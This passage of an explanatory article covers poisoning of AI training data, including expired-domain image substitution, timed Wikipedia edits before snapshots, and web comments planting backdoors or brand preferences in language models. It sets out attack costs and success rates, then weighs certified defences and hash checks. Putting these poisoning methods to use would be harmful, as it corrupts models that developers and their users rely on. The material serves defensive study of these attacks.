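Someone who buys expired domains can poison only the copies of a dataset that are downloaded afterwards. To measure how often the ten datasets were still being downloaded, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each, three with the most images and three at random, and logged the requests. They received about 15 million a month, many of them from ordinary visitors and web crawlers. They counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC3M, 2,401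 IP addresses requested images in a month, and 64 met all of these conditions.

Over six months the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The true number may be higher, because a download spread over several machines would fail the 90% test. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received a poisoned image.

The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out this attack. They searched for domains that had changed both owner and images since a dataset's release. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one, which a speculator had bought and which returned an advertisement to every request. They found none in LAION-400M. Images in that dataset often change for innocent reasons, and by August 2022, 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one image that had changed. The researchers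 inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. That is a small sample because an attacker needs only a handful of domains, and the search does not cover later years.

### What 1,000 replaced images can do

An attacker who controls only the images, and not the captions, must use existing captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether such an attacker could still poison a model. They chose ten ImageNet labels, such as "apple", that each appeared in at least 1,000 captions of images on domains that could be bought cheaply. For each label, they picked one unrelated image and used it to replace 1,000 images whose captions mentioned the label in their own copy of LAION-400M. They then trained a CLIP model, which learns to match images with text and can classify an image by finding the label that fits it best.

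The model gave six of the ten chosen images the attacker's label. In a second test, the attack made nine of ten harmless pictures trip the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, again with 1,000 replacements each. These success rates are rough, since each is based on ten targets and a single trained model. The 1,000 images are only 0.00025% of the dataset, about a fortieth of what $60 can buy. The domains needed for all ten labels would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

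### The $60 attack in two units

Suppose a developer wants to use the partition vote from the first section to get a certificate against the $60 attack on LAION-400M. The calculation applies Levine and Feizi's formula to measurements from Carlini and colleagues, who did not do this calculation themselves.

A share of 0.01% of 408 million is 40,800 images. Each replacement counts as two changes, so the certificate has to cover 81,600. Even a unanimous vote covers only half as many changes as there are models, so the developer needs

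2 × 2 × 40,800 = 163,200 partitions,

and each of them gets 408,000,000 / 163,200 = 2,500 images.

Training 163,200 models on separate partitions is hopeless. When Wang and Feizi split ImageNet into 16 partitions, each still held about 80,000 images, for a task with only 1,000 classes. The calculation also assumes that all 163,200 models agree.

The developer can do slightly better by hashing each image's address, which the list fixes, instead of its pixels. A replaced image then stays in the same partition as the original and can change only one vote, so 81,600 partitions of 5,000 images each are enough.

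Hashing only the domain part of the address helps far more. This is a source-keyed partition, like the one FLCert builds from user IDs. A domain's name stays the same when its owner changes, so its partition does too, and an attacker who buys d domains can change at most d votes. A unanimous vote of about 2d models is then enough, however many images the domains host.

Carlini and colleagues price the attack at $60 but don't say how many domains it takes, so that number has to come from price lists. Google Cloud's *Cloud Domains pricing* lists .com, .net and .org names at $12 a year. TechRadar's *Google Domains review* gives the same starting price for Google Domains, the registrar whose prices the researchers used. $60 buys five domains at $12 each, or eight at $7, the price of Google Cloud's cheapest ending, .de. The researchers' own purchases suggest a similar number. They bought six domains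 per dataset, and Carlini says in his slides that he now owns 0.01% of LAION-400M and of several other datasets.

Withstanding an attacker who controls five domains takes ten partitions of about 41 million images each, or eleven if ties go to the wrong answer. Withstanding eight takes 16 or 17 partitions, with at least 24 million images in each. The table compares the two units for the $60 attack and for a $1,000 attack that controls 0.05% of the images. It assumes $12 per domain, a unanimous vote and ties that go to the right answer.

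| | $60 attack | $1,000 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images replaced | 40,800 | 204,000 |
| Partitions needed when counting images | 163,200 | 816,000 |
| Images in each | 2,500 | 500 |
| Domains bought | 5 | 83 |
| Partitions needed when counting domains | 10 | 166 |
| Images in each, on average | 41 million | 2.5 million |

Real votes are rarely unanimous, so a developer would want more partitions than the minimum. With 100 partitions keyed by domain, each would hold about four million images on average, more than all of CC3M. The winning class would need a lead of ten votes, such as 55 to 45, to withstand five hostile domains.

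In such an ensemble of 100 models, the developer could assign images to partitions by hashing each full address. The 40,800 replaced images would then spread evenly, about 400 to a partition, and the attacker may have changed every model. If the developer hashes only the domain, the replaced images all fall in at most five partitions, where they make up about 0.2% of the data. The models trained on those partitions may well be compromised, but the other 95 or more train on no replaced images.

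A certificate that counts images does better against the smaller attack in the researchers' test. Replacing 1,000 images counts as 2,000 changes. A unanimous vote of 4,000 models, each trained on about 102,000 images, covers that many changes. That is still many models, and an attacker who can afford 40,800 images has no reason to replace only 1,000.

### What a domain is worth as a unit

A budget counted in domains, like one counted in accounts, converts easily into a price. At $7 or more per domain, an attacker must spend at least $357 to buy the 51 domains needed to exceed a budget of 50. Unlike the number of images, this price doesn't depend on how much each domain hosts. The drawback is that a domain with six images uses up as much of the budget as one with 8,000.

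Domains vary widely in how many examples they supply. LAION-400M has an average of about 73 images per domain, but if $60 bought five domains, those domains hosted over 8,000 images each. *OmniCorpus* (2024), a dataset of web pages with their images, draws on 14 million domains, with a mean of 615 images per domain and a median of six. The smaller half of those domains can therefore hold at most 42 million images in total, about 0.5% of the dataset's images. The pattern also appears in much smaller collections. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of information extracted from web pages, 56.3% of domains supply a single example, while the ten largest supply 44.2% of all examples. *ALLaVA* (2024) uses 469,000 LAION images from 122,000 domains, an average of fewer than four per domain.

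At the other extreme, a few hosts supply enormous numbers of images. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that cdn.shopify.com, a host belonging to the online-shop platform Shopify, supplies about 6% of LAION-2B-en, or roughly 139 million images. If a developer split this dataset into 100 partitions by domain, the average partition would hold 23 million images. The one with Shopify would hold at least six times as many, most of them presumably product photos, but the model trained on it would have one vote, like the others.

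The developer could limit how many images each domain contributes. This doesn't weaken the certificate, as long as the choice of which images to keep from a domain depends only on that domain's images. But it would discard data, including more than 99% of Shopify's images if the limit were one million.

Some text datasets are easier to divide. Elazar and colleagues found that the largest domain in C4, a cleaned collection of 365 million web pages, supplies less than 0.05% of the pages. With 100 partitions, that domain would make up at most about 5% of the partition it landed in. But in mC4-en, a larger collection, google.com alone supplies over 5% of the documents.

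#### One domain, many people

Most of the biggest domains are services that host other people's pictures. Blogspot and WordPress together supply more than 10% of the images in *OmniCorpus*, and Flickr, Imgur, Amazon and several storage networks also have large shares. WordPress domains are also among the most common in CommonPool, the collection of image addresses behind *DataComp* (2023).

A partition keyed by domain treats each of these services as a single source. This has one advantage, which is that any number of hostile users on one service can change only one vote. After the release of Stable Diffusion, for example, users of the art site ArtStation uploaded images that said "NoAI" in order to taint the training data of future models, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) recounts. However many artists took part, a certificate counted in domains would count them as one source.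 (They were adding new images to a live site, so this was not split-view poisoning.)

The disadvantage is that one hostile blogger uses up as much of the budget as the owner of the entire service would. The price per domain also becomes a poor measure of what an attack costs, because a blogger doesn't have to buy blogspot.com. Before a list is compiled, someone could post images from free accounts on Blogspot, WordPress, Flickr and Imgur, and so reach up to four partitions.

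The developer could instead treat each blog or shop as a separate source, which would also make the partitions more equal in size. But an attacker can create free blogs as easily as the fake clients in the previous section, and a break-in at the hosting company could then affect every partition.

For ordinary websites, the safer choice is the registered domain, the part of the name that someone pays for. Whoever buys example.com also controls shop.example.com and images.example.com, so if the developer hashed full hostnames, a single purchase could change several votes. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, 10,295 hostnames belong to only 8,155 registered domains.

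#### When a subject lives on one site

Partitioning by domain can also make the model worse even without an attack. FLCert lost accuracy when its clients held skewed mixtures of digits, and websites are far more specialised than that. For example, arxiv.org, an archive of scientific papers, makes up more than 12% of the text dataset RedPajama, according to Elazar and colleagues. If RedPajama were split by domain into 100 partitions, one model would train on all of these papers, and the other 99 would learn science only from other websites. Hashing by document would give every model about 1% of the papers.

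Something similar would happen with a rare musical instrument if all the photographs of it came from one museum's website. Only one model would learn to recognise the instrument, and the other 99 would outvote it. A better voting rule would not fix this, because when the right answer depends entirely on one domain, the domain's owner can change it. No method can both learn such an answer and guarantee it against that owner, so a developer can only certify subjects that several independent sites cover.

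#### No published certificate

No published certificate appears to count web domains, although a short search of the literature could have missed one. Recent work still limits poison by the number of corrupted training examples. Rose and Oprea (2026) do this in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, even though they combine many kinds of limits on an attacker in a single proof, including how far each image or label may change and whether the attacker may also tamper with the test input.

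Certifying by domain requires little new mathematics, because FLCert's argument for disjoint groups carries over with domain names in place of user IDs. An experiment is still needed to measure how much accuracy models lose when trained on the uneven partitions of a dataset like LAION. A per-domain certificate would also cover only outputs that models can vote on, such as a CLIP model's choice among 1,000 labels. An image generator trained on the same data produces a different picture every time, so its outputs can't be decided by majority vote.

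The nearest proposal from Carlini and colleagues, which has no proof, is to trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need to poison many sites to get a pair accepted. Carlini and colleagues leave the details to future work. A rule like this would also discard most pairs that appear on only one site.

### Checking each image against a hash

A developer can block split-view poisoning more directly by checking that each downloaded image is still the original. The dataset's maintainer computes a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code that changes completely if even one pixel does, and publishes it next to the image's address. The developer hashes each downloaded image and discards it if the result doesn't match the published hash. With a standard such as SHA-256, making a different image with the same hash is practically impossible,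 so a domain's new owner can no longer substitute their own image.

The new owner can still make images disappear by returning nothing or something that fails the check. In the units used above, hashes turn each replacement into a deletion, which halves the number of changes from 81,600 to 40,800. The practical improvement is much greater, because removing 0.01% of a dataset at random does little harm, and the same images would be missing anyway if nobody had bought the expired domains. The CLIP test worked because the attacker could attach a new picture to an old caption, and hashes prevent that.

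Hash checks also discard many good images. Websites often compress, crop or resize their pictures, or upload sharper versions, and these changes alter the hash just as an attack would. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on CC3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of these matched their original hash. A developer who required a match would lose 1.8 million surviving images, almost all of them presumably harmless, to keep out any poisoned images an attacker had placed at about 1% of the addresses.

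LAION-400M changes quickly too. Five months after its release, 175 million of its images no longer looked quite the same in an automatic comparison, and most of these would probably fail a hash check.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the data, and COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider perceptual hashing a meaningful defence.

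Before their study, only PubFig and FaceScrub among the ten datasets came with cryptographic hashes of the images, and hardly anyone used them. Of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one could check the hashes. LAION-5B had published hashes, but only of the addresses and captions, which an attacker cannot change.

By the 2024 version of their paper, the researchers had contacted the maintainers, and six more datasets had then added SHA-256 hashes of the images: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers had also added an optional check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three newer datasets, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had come out without hashes, even though the first version of the study was already public.

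The reviewers who accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are absent, so it exposes no new flaw in established security methods. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks, and compared their attack to software exploits that persist because programmers don't always apply the known fix. They also acknowledged a good reason to leave the checks out, writing that LAION-400M's maintainers made hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

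When a developer does run the check, a match proves only that the image is the one the maintainer hashed. If an attacker had already poisoned the page when the maintainer hashed the image, the poisoned image will pass the check. A general web crawl such as Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy to compare with.

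## Wikipedia snapshots: one domain, many editors, a short window

Hash checks can't catch poison that was already on a page when someone copied it, so an attacker may need to control the page only at that moment. Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and other editors usually revert vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers download and train on. If the snapshot process copies an article between a bad edit and its reversal, the bad version stays permanently in that snapshot and in every dataset built from it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning, because the attacker edits the article just before the snapshot.

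Some models have been trained mostly or entirely on these snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the training words for BERT, an influential language model from 2018, and the multilingual version of BERT was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

### An estimate from 18 months of edits

Carlini and colleagues used past edits, rather than making their own, to estimate how often frontrunning could succeed. They collected all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by the words editors usually use in their comments. They assumed each revert undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. About 32% of reverts took more than an hour. The snapshot process was also regular enough that the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour.

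From these measurements they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot. An edit fails if it is made after the article has been copied, or so early that someone reverts it before the copy. The 6.5% is the average chance of avoiding both, assuming one edit to each article, so poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia would require editing every article. In the first section, 250 documents were enough to compromise the language models. To get that many poisoned articles into a snapshot, an attacker would need to make about 3,850 edits within the day or so that the snapshot takes.

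The researchers don't expect an attacker to reach 6.5%, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans misbehaving users' addresses. They also used hindsight to choose the timing most favourable to the attacker. Other choices make the estimate too low. Where they were unsure when the process had copied an article, they made the assumption less favourable to the attacker, and they allowed only one attempt per article. Reverts also cover only the vandalism that somebody noticed, and an unnoticed edit will be in the next snapshot whenever the attacker makes it.

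The estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 appeared easier to poison than English. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, which makes the process more predictable. Rate limits and bans also make the highest figures unlikely. The lowest figures don't prove safety, because edits are so rare in some small Wikipedias, such as the Slovak and Slovenian ones, that the method can establish only a very low minimum.

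### One site, 250 articles or 77 accounts

Suppose the attacker does get 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot. Counted by domain, the attack is one unit, and if the training data is partitioned by domain, it can change only one vote. But as with the blogging services in the previous section, counting by domain treats someone who can alter a few hundred articles for an hour as if they owned the site. Partitioning BERT's training data by domain would also put over three quarters of the words in a single partition.

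The developer also has to recognise Wikipedia's text wherever it appears. According to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, this text may reach language models more often through larger collections such as Common Crawl than through Wikipedia's own snapshots. If the developer labels the snapshot and the crawled pages as separate sources, an edit that appears in both can change two votes.

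The attack counts as 250 units when the unit is an article. Hashing each article's title keeps the old and new versions in the same partition, so 250 edited articles can change at most 250 votes, and a unanimous vote of 500 models is enough to withstand the attack. Levine and Feizi's usual method counts each edited article as two changes, which would raise the requirement to 1,000 models.

Counting by account is harder than in federated learning because an article has many authors. If a developer assigns articles to partitions by hashing the name of each article's last editor, an attacker who edits 250 articles from one account moves them from the partitions of up to 250 earlier editors into the attacker's own, so that account can change 251 votes. Hashing the name of the article's creator keeps articles in place, but the 250 articles may have 250 different creators, so the edits may still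 affect up to 250 partitions. Dividing the text by who wrote each passage would leave models training on fragments, and the developer would still have to decide where to count a passage that an attacker deleted.

Even if the developer could assign text to accounts, the budget would depend on how many accounts an attacker can get. Rate limits help because they set the minimum number of accounts needed for a given number of edits. One account could make all 3,850 edits without a limit, but an attacker would need 77 accounts if Wikipedia allowed each one 50 edits during the snapshot (a made-up figure).

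### Other sites with many authors

Code repositories, forums and blogging services have the same problem in different forms. Each row of the table describes a single attacker.

| What the attacker does | Registered domains | Subdomains | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits Wikipedia in 104 languages | 1 | 104 | 1 |
| Opens 50 blogs under one login | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Posts on a forum under 200 names | 1 | 1 | 200 |
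| Contributes bad code to 30 projects on a code-hosting site | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Buys a lapsed domain and sets up 50 subdomains | 1 | 50 | none |

The counts differ because each unit identifies something different. A registered domain identifies whoever pays for the name. A subdomain identifies whatever the domain's owner uses it for, such as a language on Wikipedia or one person's blog on Blogspot. An account identifies a login.

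Partitioning by account works best on forums, where each post has one author. But the developer first has to split threads into posts, because a training example that holds an entire thread mixes many accounts, as a Wikipedia article does. For code, the obvious choice is to hash the name of the account that owns each project. All of a hostile owner's projects then share a partition and can change only one vote. This doesn't limit the contributor in the fourth row to one vote. If 30 different people own the 30 projects and accept the bad code, that contributor can change 30 votes with one account.

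A developer splitting a large host into smaller sources should consider who can change each training example, as well as who created it. If many people can change the same example, assigning examples to partitions by a single person's name will not confine each person's influence to one partition.

### Time as the unit of counting

The number of articles, accounts or websites that an attacker can use is hard to limit in advance. In *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, Wang and Feizi (2023) propose limiting the time an attack takes instead, because an attacker can post more material or pose as more users but can't backdate the posts.

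Every training example in their threat model has a birth date, the time when it became available for collection. They measure an attack in two ways:

earliness = t_end − t_first + 1

duration = t_last − t_first + 1

Here t_first and t_last are the birth dates of the earliest and latest poisoned examples, and t_end is when data collection ends. If collection ends in December and the poisoned examples date from March to May of the same year, the attack has an earliness of ten months and a duration of three.

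The attacker may insert and remove any number of examples, as long as every inserted or removed example has a birth date within the period when the attacker was active. The attacker can still influence dates in ordinary ways, for instance by blocking someone's upload and posting it again later.

Their defence, temporal aggregation, applies the partition vote to periods of time. At the end of each period, the developer trains a new model on the data from the last n periods, and the newest k models vote. In the simplest version, n is one and each model is trained on a single month of data. Someone who adds a million fake examples to one month, or deletes all the genuine ones, can ruin only that month's model, so the guarantee holds for any number of poisoned examples.

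An attack with an earliness of τ periods can affect only the newest τ models. To be safe, the winning class needs a big enough lead among the others:

W_old ≥ R_old + τ + t

W_old and R_old are the numbers of votes for the winner and a rival among the k − τ oldest models, and t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The condition must hold for every rival.

For example, 18 of 24 monthly models might classify a headline as politics and six as world news, with ties going to politics. Half the vote gap is six, but the certificate can cover more than six months, depending on which models predict world news. If the six oldest do, the prediction is safe against attacks that began up to six months ago. If the six newest do, it is safe up to 12 months, because six of the 12 models the attacker could reach already predict world news.

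For duration, the developer has to check every possible window, because the attack could have happened at any point. The number of periods each model trains on also matters more. If that number is n, each period's data goes into n models, so an attack that lasts τ periods can affect τ + n − 1 models. With 12 months of data per model, one bad month can affect 12 of the 24 models, and even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to hold only against a one-month attack, compared with a 12-month attack when each model trains on one month.

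#### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017, about 2,700 a month. The task was to predict which of 41 categories each headline belonged to. They tested on each of the last 35 months, using models trained only on headlines from earlier months, to simulate a company updating its classifier monthly.

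The task is hard. An ordinary classifier trained on the latest month got 54.09% right, and one trained on the latest 12 months did slightly worse, at 53.15%. The effect of the extra data varied widely by category. News goes out of date faster than travel articles, and with 12 months of data instead of one, accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 52% to 62% on travel.

Wang and Feizi report that an ensemble of 24 models, each trained on one month of data, lost little accuracy. For a sizable share of the headlines that an ordinary classifier gets right, they could guarantee the prediction against attacks that began no more than eight to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than six to nine months. Only about half of all headlines are classified correctly, so the guarantee covers a minority of the test set at the longer periods.

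No certificate that counts individual examples could match this. Eight months contain about 21,600 headlines, and replacing them all would count as 43,200 changes. DPA would need a unanimous vote of over 86,000 models to cover that many changes, but the 24 months of training data contain only about 65,000 headlines.

Temporal aggregation also adds little training compute for a company that updates its model every month, because the company already trains each new model and can keep the old ones. In the experiment, all the models shared a pretrained language model and differed only in a small final layer, so running 24 of them took little extra compute. A developer who needed 24 full-sized models would use far more compute for each prediction.

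### A few minutes against several years

Time is a good unit for counting poisoned data from frontrunning. Suppose a developer keeps Wikipedia's last 24 monthly snapshots, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. An attacker who gets bad edits into one snapshot can change only one vote, whether the edits hit 250 articles or all of them. A two-vote lead survives this if ties go to the original winner. If nobody reverts a bad edit, it also enters each later snapshot and affects one more model every month. A unanimous prediction can survive 12 affected models, so editors have about a year to find the edit instead of a few minutes.

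The drawback is that the ensemble is slow to learn anything new. If a country elected a president last month, only one model has been trained on the news, and the other 23 will still vote for the predecessor's name. It takes 13 months for the new president's name to be guaranteed a majority. No voting rule can avoid this entirely, because a guarantee that nothing from last month can change the answer also applies to last month's news.

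A developer with only one snapshot could try to sort its articles by date. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, includes the date of the last change with each article in its HTML snapshots. A vandalised article gets a recent date, but the edit also replaces the previous version, which might date from 2019, and so removes an example from the 2019 model. Wang and Feizi assume that an attacker who started this week can't remove anything from 2019, so the certificate wouldn't apply, and 250 edits could alter the models for dozens of different months. Keeping each revision as a separate example with its own date would solve the problem, because an edit would then only add an example.

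Counting by month works poorly against an attacker who holds a domain for years. Twenty-four monthly models can't certify anything against an attack that has lasted more than 12 months. To cover a five-year attack, the developer would need a unanimous vote of 120 monthly models, which requires ten years of data. Just 13 poisoned pages, one a month, exceed the largest certificate that 24 models can give, although the same attack is only one unit when counted by domain.

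Bought domains can also make birth dates wrong. Someone who buys a lapsed domain this year can replace an image that has been in a dataset since 2015. If the developer dates images by when they entered the dataset, the poisoned image has a date from long before the attack. If the developer uses the download date, everything downloaded this month gets the same date and can't be partitioned by it. An attacker who owns a web page can also change the dates printed on it. The HuffPost dates were more trustworthy because a contributor who submitted a headline couldn't choose its publication date.

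Even old copies of web pages in an archive are only as reliable as the archive's owner, because an altered copy can keep its original date. The Signpost (2026) reported that English Wikipedia deprecated the web archive archive.today that year, partly because of altered content.

A developer with reliable dates for its data could count domains and time together. This simple extension of the two published methods would need testing. The developer would hash the domains into ten groups and train a separate model for each group in each of 24 months, making 240 models in all. An attacker who controls d domains for m months can then affect at most d × m models. A unanimous vote can withstand 120 affected models, which is enough to cover five domains held for all 24 months, or every domain on the web during any 12. However, each model would get only a tenth of one month's data.

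### Delaying the snapshot

Frontrunning also has simpler remedies that make the attack harder but give no guarantee, and Carlini and colleagues proposed two. The first is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a given article will be copied. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism and the snapshot is spread over 24 hours, a bad edit made at an arbitrary time has roughly a 2.5 in 24 chance of being in the article when it is copied. The researchers conclude that random order would protect 89.5% of articles.

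That figure is probably a little high. They also report that about 10% of reverts take more than a day, and those alone would add at least 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves almost nothing for the other 90%. The calculation further assumes that the attacker doesn't use more accounts to put the edit back after each revert. (The remaining 10.5% may look worse than the 6.5% that an attacker could achieve without the defence. But 6.5% is a cautious minimum and 10.5% a rough estimate, so the two aren't comparable.)

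The second proposal is to copy each article, wait, and apply any corrections made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. Of the vandalism that editors eventually catch, they revert about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore reduce the share of this vandalism that gets through from about 50% to 10%. The corrections would have to come from trusted moderators, because otherwise an attacker could delete good material during the wait and the deletion would go into the snapshot.

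An attacker who knows about the delay will aim for the remaining 10% by choosing articles that few people watch or languages with few moderators. A delay also doesn't stop edits that look reasonable to human readers. It can't help with Common Crawl, because no group of editors reviews changes to the whole web.

#### What Wikimedia has changed

Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability before Carlini and colleagues published their study. The Wikimedia Foundation has since rebuilt much of its snapshot system, but for other reasons. It planned to reduce maintenance, halve the time a monthly snapshot takes, and preserve the "right to fork", which lets anyone copy the encyclopedia and start their own version. The plans include neither a random order nor a review period.

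The new export draws on Wikimedia Foundation's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*, a table that holds the current version of every page. In January 2026 the organisation decided to publish the new files and stop the second monthly snapshot, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). This halves the number of snapshots an attacker could target each year, although the announced benefit was more stable files. The older full-history files are now deprecated, but the file of current articles and a few related pages, a natural choice for training a language model, still comes from the old system. The 6.5% estimate describes that system in 2022, and the measurement would have to be repeated to get a current figure for either system.

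Developers can also get Wikipedia's text at less predictable times. Wikimedia Enterprise offers snapshots on a schedule the customer controls, including one a month with a free account. An attacker who doesn't know the date has to keep a bad edit in place until the developer downloads the text.

A developer could also add a delay without Wikimedia's help. Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* include a monthly history of Wikipedia that marks which revisions editors later reverted. A developer could wait for the next month's history, look up each revision in the snapshot, and replace the reverted ones with earlier versions. This would catch most of the vandalism that editors eventually undo. But the history marks reverts by anyone, so an attacker could get a good revision replaced by reverting it. To prevent this, the developer would still have to decide which editors' reverts to trust.

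## Comments and site networks: one actor on many domains

Comment forms let one person write on thousands of domains that belong to other people, whereas Wikipedia gathers many authors on one domain. If a developer partitions training data by domain, an attacker who buys websites pays at least a few dollars for each vote, but leaving a comment on someone else's website is usually free.

### From a comment form to a training set

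Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a random web page would end up in a language model's training data. They took pages that Common Crawl had collected in late 2025, replaced the existing comments with their own text (a question and answer of about 38 words), and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published training set. They posted nothing on live websites, but to check that comments show up in a page's text, they posted some on private test copies of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments.

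The estimate has three stages. First, the page must have a comment section, and 3.4% of the 181,857 pages scanned did. Second, the program that turns a web page into plain text must keep the comment, which it did 71.9% of the time. Third, the page must get through the filters, and 5.5% did. The table shows how many of 190,000 random pages would remain after each stage, with the filters listed separately.

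| Step | Share that passes | Pages left of 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,645 |
| Simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 1,338 |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 540 |
| A classifier rates the quality as high enough | 47.1% | 255 |

Multiplied together, the three stages give 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, so about 0.13% of attempts succeed. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the results section has 0.13%, which is what the stages multiply to.) To get 250 poisoned documents into the final training set, the number that was enough in the experiments from the first section, an attacker would have to try

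250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

With the introduction's figure it would be about 167,000, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

The figure of 190,000 overstates the work, because most of those attempts fail on pages that have no comment section. An attacker who skips these pages needs to post only about 6,300 comments. But the simulation had no moderators or spam filters, and it counted every page with comments as open to attack. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues report that only 23% of pages with comments accept them from people without an account. (That count covers 372,883 pages with comments, more than the whole main sample, so only the proportion is useful here.) If an attacker could use only those pages, and those pages survived the filters as often as the rest, the success rate would drop to 0.03% and 250 documents would take about 820,000 random pages.

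Removing duplicate documents didn't affect the comments' survival, presumably because 38 repeated words are a small part of an otherwise unique page. Survival also didn't rise significantly when the attacker used a language model to help reword the comments over successive rounds.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which matters more. When Graf and colleagues tried it, claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65% of documents, but the trigger phrase for a backdoor survived in 7% and random characters in about 1%. The finding about 250 documents concerned backdoors, so rewriting may stop many of the attacks that need the fewest documents.

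An ad network can place an outsider's content on far more websites than any commenter could reach, but advertisements turned out not to pose a poisoning risk. The page that Common Crawl saves contains only an empty slot, which a visitor's browser fills later. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million ad slots.

### What 250 comments do to a domain budget

If the 250 comments are on 250 different websites, they can affect 250 domain-keyed partitions, and a developer needs a unanimous vote of about 500 models to withstand them. Hashing each page's full address gives the same number, as hashing article titles did for Wikipedia. Against this attack, a budget counted in domains protects no better than one counted in examples. It may well protect less, because domains vary so much in size that a developer can't make as many usable partitions from them.

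Consider again the 100 domain-keyed models that a $60 purchase of expired domains could reach only five of. Comments on 250 random websites would reach about

100 × (1 − 0.99^250) ≈ 92

of the 100 models, and no vote can be certified against that.

But each of those models would be trained on only two or three of the comments. If each needs 250 poisoned documents to misbehave, as a model trained on all the data does, the attacker has to get around 25,000 comments into the training set to compromise half the models, which means posting over 600,000. The vote could therefore withstand far more poisoned comments than its certificate guarantees. This is a guess about how models behave, though, and the proof assumes that one poisoned document is enough to compromise a model.

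### Whether the comments change the model

Graf and colleagues also trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on poisoned data. The poisoned text favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus, and made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted name than to the same statement with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data did so a little over half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate for three of the model sizes, before and after instruction tuning (further training on sample conversations that turns a raw model into an assistant).

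| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

The raw models clearly picked up the preference. Instruction tuning, which used no poisoned data, removed most of it, and removed more from the larger models. At the highest rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest less than 15%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of names, the two or three points left in the largest model could be chance. The table is for poison written as a conversation with user and assistant labels, which a filter could easily spot. When the poison had no labels and looked more like an ordinary comment, the largest model shifted by 18.2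 points before tuning and −0.3 points after.

The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate, 0.001%, amounts to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of the length used in the simulation. At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to place that many. These experiments show that thousands of copies or variants of this kind of text can influence a raw model, though much of the effect may disappear before anyone uses the finished assistant. They don't show that 250 comments could change which car a model recommends.

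### The Pravda network: one operator, many sites

An actor may also own all the websites. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin sites that pose as local news outlets and rapidly publish machine-translated articles. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) trace it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and its owner.

Counts of the network's sites vary. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 and counted over 190 websites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). A later count, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, found 182 domains and subdomains aimed at at least 74 countries and regions. CheckFirst, a research company that tracks the sites with DFRLab, lists 140 subdomains and over 83 countries for late 2024 and early 2025 in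 *“Pravda” Network*.

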